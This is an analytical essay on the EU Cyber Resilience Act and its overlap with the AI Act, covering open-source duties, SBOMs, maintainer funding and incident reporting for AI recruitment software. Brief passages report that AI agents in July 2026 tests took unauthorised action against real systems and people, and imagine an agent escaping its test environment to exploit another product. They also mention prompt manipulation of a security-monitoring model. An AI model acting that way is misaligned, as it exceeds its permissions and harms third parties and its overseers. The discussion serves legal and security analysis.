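Ruohonen and Timmers also have a doubt about deterrence. Article 64(10) exempts stewards from administrative fines for any breach of the Act, which they say casts "a small doubt" on enforcement. The doubt does seem small for foundations, because authorities can still require a steward to take corrective action under Article 52(3). Fining a foundation that lives on donations could also backfire, because it might stop supporting the library and leave it less secure. The exemption is harder to defend when it covers a profitable company that is the steward of its own free edition.

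### Attestation and reports to maintainers

Ruohonen and Timmers identify two provisions that many lobbyists overlooked and that could make open source safer. One is Article 25, which provides for voluntary security attestation. Developers, users or others could assess open source software against some or all of the essential requirements. This would be useful because recital 19 does not let stewards affix the CE marking to the software they support. The camera company therefore has no official mark to rely on and must examine the library, as must every other company that uses it. A single attestation could save them much of this work. Ruohonen and Timmers write as if attestation programmes were certain to be developed, but Article 25 only empowers the Commission to set them up. According to Fermigier, no programme existed in September 2026.

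Article 13(6) will probably have more effect. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. It must also share any fix it has written, a requirement Ruohonen and Timmers do not mention. Suppose the camera company discovers that a malformed video file crashes the library. At present it can patch its own copy and tell no one, leaving every other product that uses the library exposed. From December 2027 it will have to tell the maintainer and share the patch. The maintainer does not have to accept the patch, and one written for a camera may not suit a library that also runs on phones and servers.

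The company can do this only if it knows what its product contains. Annex I requires a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the product's components. When someone announces a flaw in the library, the company can search its SBOMs to see which cameras are affected. However, an SBOM has to cover only "top-level dependencies", the components that a product uses directly. If the camera uses a streaming package that in turn uses the video library, the library may not appear. Ruohonen and Timmers do not discuss this limit, but it is serious because companies most easily lose track of components that other components bring in.

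Manufacturers do not have to publish their SBOMs. Market surveillance authorities can request one when they need it to check compliance, and must keep it confidential. This general power is in Annex VII. Ruohonen and Timmers instead cite Article 13(25), which lets authorities collect SBOMs for a whole category of products to assess how far the EU depends on particular components. Maintainers have no right to see any SBOM, so the video library's maintainers will not learn through the Act which products contain it and cannot warn the manufacturers individually.

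Reporting also requires contact details. Ruohonen and Timmers note that finders have often struggled to find out whom to contact, and they welcome the duty to publish a contact address. But this duty applies to manufacturers, while reports under Article 13(6) often go from a manufacturer to a maintainer. A volunteer maintainer does not have to publish an address or answer messages. A good steward will make sure that someone does. If a library has no steward, a company may find only a public bug tracker, which is a bad place to describe an unpatched flaw.

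### Who pays for the work?

Even maintainers with no legal duties are likely to get more work, because manufacturers will report flaws to them, send them patches and ask them questions about security. The Act does not require anyone to pay them. In *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software*, Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami (2024) examined 68 grants that two funders had listed on their websites by late November 2024. The Sovereign Tech Agency, backed by the German government, made 44 of them, and OpenSSF made the other 24 from a fund that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies helped to set up.

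The researchers classified each grant by software type and up to three main purposes. Package managers and other supply chain software received the most grants, 25, followed by network libraries with 12. Four grants dealt with SBOMs. Only one had compliance and assurance among its main purposes, though the funders' descriptions were often just a few paragraphs long.

The paper gives the average grant as a little below four thousand euros, which must be a slip for four hundred thousand. It then calculates that the average grant would pay about six engineers €5,000 a month for a year, or €360,000 in total. That is a useful sum for one project, but 68 grants can reach only a small share of the libraries in commercial products. Ruohonen and colleagues also found that the EU's own funding schemes had largely excluded stewards, and argued that the two funders had partly filled the gap.

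The EU has since funded tools through OCCTET, a project that helps smaller organisations identify software components, address vulnerabilities and prepare compliance documents. Loungou (2026) announced the results in *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare for the EU*. The tools may spare maintainers some questions, but the project does not pay for their time. Fermigier still lists who pays maintainers as an unresolved issue.

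Manufacturers now have a stronger reason to pay for the maintenance of open source libraries, because a flaw in one can put their own product in breach of the law. But each still gains if a competitor pays instead. Article 13(6) may strengthen this incentive, since a fix that one company shares with the maintainer can benefit every other company that uses the library.

Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reported a warning from OpenSSF that 66% of open source practitioners were unaware of the compliance deadline and unready for it. Ordinary contributors have no duties to prepare for, so the figure is more worrying for developers who earn money from their software and may not realise that the Act treats them as manufacturers.

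## How does the Act apply to AI systems?

Ruohonen has written little about how the Cyber Resilience Act applies to AI. His closest work is *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski, 2025), which compares how five EU laws treat risk: the Act, the GDPR, NIS2, the Critical Entities Resilience directive and the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which created EU security certificates. The paper found that all five rely on the usual definition of risk, the likelihood of an event combined with its impact. None recognises acceptable risk, which a system's owner knowingly tolerates, or residual risk, which remains after defences are in place.

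The three authors left out Articles 11 and 12 of the Act "on purpose", which link it to general product safety law and to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. They considered the omission harmless for their questions, but the AI Act would have been an exception to the pattern, because its Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce residual risk to a level they judge acceptable. Ruohonen and colleagues suggest further research on the AI Act, but Ruohonen does not seem to have taken it up since. Readers have to consult the legal texts and other authors on the link between the two laws.

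### When an AI system is a product

The Act has no special test for AI, so a chatbot app, a camera that recognises faces and a program that ranks job applications all count as products if someone supplies them commercially and they can connect to a device or network. A file of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) is harder to classify on its own, because Article 3 defines software as computer code. Once a company builds the weights into a program, the weights are part of that company's product.

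Many AI products send their users' requests to a model that another company runs. If a maker of recruitment software rents access to a large model, the Act usually covers the software but not the model, because the maker is not responsible for the model's design.

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, applied the Act to SEUXDR, a product that monitors a company's computers for attacks and uses a language model to read the alerts and choose a response. Several of the researchers work for its maker, Clone Systems. The team put the product in Class I of the "important" category, where Annex III lists security monitoring systems with or without AI. Three standard methods for listing threats missed risks specific to the model, such as unsafe actions and manipulated prompts, so the team took these from a separate catalogue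 of AI controls. They matched these risks to the requirement to disturb other devices and networks as little as possible. That requirement fits the risk that the model wrongly cuts a healthy computer off the network, but the confidentiality requirement would better fit the risk that someone tricks the model into revealing data.

The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include weaknesses in a model. It also bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Developers know that manipulated input can mislead language models, and they have no complete fix, so on a strict reading the ban could keep every product with such a model off the market. The Act ties the ban to the manufacturer's own risk assessment, which can allow these products to be sold, but it does not say how much remaining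 risk a manufacturer may accept. This gap, which Ruohonen and colleagues found, is likely to cause more trouble for AI products than for most others.

### Counting compliance towards the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses in its Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in products that other safety laws in its Annex I already regulate. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk system that is also a product with digital elements counts as meeting the security part of Article 15 on three conditions:

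- The product meets the requirements in Part I of the Cyber Resilience Act's Annex I.
- The manufacturer's handling of vulnerabilities meets those in Part II.
- The EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act as a substitute for compliance with the AI Act's security requirements. Canavese, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering challenges of cybersecurity cross-regulation in EU legislation*, similarly write that the AI Act delegates these requirements to the Cyber Resilience Act. Both descriptions slightly overstate what compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act achieves, because of the third condition. Article 15 of the AI Act names threats specific to AI, such as tampering with training data, which Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act does not mention.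 A manufacturer that has worked through Annex I still has to show that it has dealt with these threats. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, conclude that the two laws' partial alignment leaves room for uncertainty.

For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's conformity procedure normally covers both laws. Makers of recruitment software assess themselves under Article 43 of the AI Act, so no outside body checks the product's security under either law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with this year's amendments. The exception is important and critical products for which the AI Act would allow self-assessment but the Cyber Resilience Act would require an outside assessor. For these, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure applies to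 cybersecurity and the AI Act's procedure to everything else. AI systems that are not high-risk follow only the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since late July, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not amend the Cyber Resilience Act, whose Annex I applies from 11 December 2027. Recruitment software, an Annex III use, will therefore have to meet Article 15 of the AI Act for nine days before its maker can rely on Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act.

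The lack of technical standards is a more practical problem. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Makers therefore have no official benchmark yet for the level of security that the third condition requires them to demonstrate.

### An attack on CV-screening software

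Suppose a company sells AI software that employers install on their own servers to rank job applicants. The software is high-risk under the AI Act because Annex III includes AI for employment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In February 2028, attackers exploit a flaw in the software at one employer and copy the applicants' data. The company becomes aware of this at 09:00 on Monday 7 February.

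| | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw | An incident or malfunction of the AI system that leads to serious harm of a listed kind |
| First deadline | Tuesday 8 February, 09:00 | Tuesday 22 February at the latest, or as soon as the company establishes a link between its system and the harm |
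| Later deadlines | Thursday 10 February, 09:00, then 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | No further fixed deadline |
| Recipient | The CSIRT of the country where the company mainly takes security decisions, and ENISA | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred |

The company clearly has to report under the Cyber Resilience Act. Whether it must also report under the AI Act depends on the kind of harm. The AI Act lists death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A theft of data fits only the last of these. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a failure to secure the applicants' files would probably count. This seems to hold even if the flaw was in an ordinary login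 page and the model worked properly, because the login page is part of the system the company sells.

As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, the AI Act's definition depends on harm that has already happened. The Cyber Resilience Act requires no harm. If the attackers had broken in and found an empty database, the company would have had to report only under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the software had unlawfully ranked women lower without any attack, only the AI Act's duty could have applied. The AI Act also sets deadlines by type of harm, with two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases.

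Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, the employer too must report a serious incident, first to the software company and then to the authorities. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends notifying both at the same time. The company cannot see what happens on the employer's servers, so the employer's message will often start the company's 24-hour reporting period under the Cyber Resilience Act. The employer may also have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR.

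A report under one law does not replace a report under the other, because Article 12 covers only the security requirement in Article 15. In Finland, for example, the AI Act authorities supervise high-risk AI systems, while the agency Traficom oversees the market for other products, according to Digital Watch's *Finland proposes rules for EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A Finnish AI authority could therefore learn of the same attack twice, first from the CSIRT and up to two weeks later from the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that if the company had built the software on its own general-purpose model, it would send the AI Act report to the Commission's AI Office instead.

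The same attack in late 2026 would be harder to judge. The serious-incident duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. If the postponement includes Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, a company could argue that the duty covers no systems until December 2027. The duty to report exploited flaws already applies to the software, whether or not it is high-risk.

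### If the tool is only a web service

Now suppose employers use the same tool only through a website and install nothing. Under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, such software is normally outside the Cyber Resilience Act. If attackers used the same flaw to copy the same data, the company would not have to report it under Article 14. It also could not rely on Article 12, so it would have to meet Article 15 of the AI Act directly. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents would not change, because it does not depend on how customers receive the software.

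NIS2 may fill part of the gap if the company is large enough and counts as a cloud provider. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026), a paper on connected vehicles, gives the directive's reporting deadlines as 24 hours, 72 hours and one month. Authorities might therefore still hear about the attack quickly, but as an incident at an organisation rather than a flaw in a product.

A small addition could make the Cyber Resilience Act apply to the service. If the company supplied a plug-in that sent applications from an employer's personnel system to the company's servers for ranking, the plug-in would be a product. The servers would count as its remote data processing, so the Act would cover flaws in them too. Canavese and colleagues find the exact limits of such an assessment unclear. Because the Act would cover the plug-in but not the website alone, companies have a reason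 to offer only the website, even though applicants face much the same risk either way.

### AI agents that find and exploit flaws

AI also affects products that contain none, because attackers can use it to look for their flaws. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, have already undermined the Act. By his account, the Act requires a careful process instead of flawless products, and this works only if four assumptions hold:

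- Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
- A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale.
- Exploitation is rare enough to stand out.
- Fixes keep pace with discovery.

Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Act can still work if the first assumption fails, because manufacturers can deal with the most dangerous flaws first and document their choices. He argues that agents have made the other three false too, so the reporting trigger and the one-time conformity check now mean little. His company, Alias Robotics, sells the kind of AI-run defence he proposes as the remedy.

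He supports the claim about speed with data on 3,549 cases of exploitation. The median time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. But he acknowledges that most of the fall preceded capable AI agents, and that the data cover only exploited flaws. He repeated the analysis with ENISA's database, but 99.8% of its exploited flaws also appear in the US catalogue. The figures are good evidence that manufacturers have less time to patch, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

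There is also independent evidence that agents can attack real systems. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite July 2026 reports by the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers. All three described agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. This evidence supports Mayoral-Vilches's view of what agents can do, though tests cannot measure how often criminals use them.

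His argument about the "actively exploited" trigger is less convincing. He expects evidence of exploitation to be either everywhere, because automated tools constantly probe every exposed product, or nowhere, because agents leave fainter traces. But probing alone does not count as exploitation under the Act. His data contain only a few hundred exploited flaws a year (620 in 2024), which he notes are a small and falling share of all published flaws. If successful attacks multiply, authorities will receive more reports, adding to their workload. Fainter traces would be a bigger problem, because manufacturers report only what they become aware of. But the research he relies on here, which he co-wrote, found that AI makes it harder to tell who carried out an attack, and the Act does not require manufacturers to know that.

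The July tests point to another gap in the reporting trigger. If an agent leaves its test environment and exploits a flaw in someone else's product, it does so without the system owner's permission, but there may be no "malicious actor". Read literally, the Act might not require the manufacturer to report the flaw, even though the agent has exploited it.

*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) makes a stronger criticism of the trigger. When AI makes flaws easy to find, manufacturers will know about many that they have not fixed. A company can rate such a flaw and postpone the repair without telling the authorities. Even after the duty to fix flaws takes effect in December 2027, the authorities may not learn how many remain unfixed. Making companies report every known flaw would solve this, but it would also create the government-held collection that security experts opposed in 2023.

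Mayoral-Vilches is right that a product can pass its conformity check and become easy to attack a week later without any change to it. The Act requires a new check only if someone substantially modifies the product. But he goes too far when he calls the certificate false, because passing the check never meant that nobody would find new flaws. Manufacturers must keep testing products, updating the risk assessment and fixing flaws throughout the support period. Under Article 57, authorities can also order measures against a compliant product if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers people's safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. An authority could use this power to take attackers' growing abilities into account, though Mayoral-Vilches writes that the Act has no way to do so. It would have to act product by product, which may be too slow if one technique works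 against thousands of products.

As a remedy, he wants conformity to depend on continuous defence by AI agents under human supervision. In his tests, an attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives against an unprotected humanoid robot and 75% against an unprotected robotic lawn mower. Those figures fell to 14% and 8% when the robots ran his company's product. He describes the unprotected robots as fully conformant, but the humanoid used the same built-in encryption keys as every other unit in its fleet, which would be hard to reconcile with the Act's security requirements. The tests suggest that the defence helps badly secured robots. He would have to repeat them on robots that comply with the Act to show that compliance is not enough.
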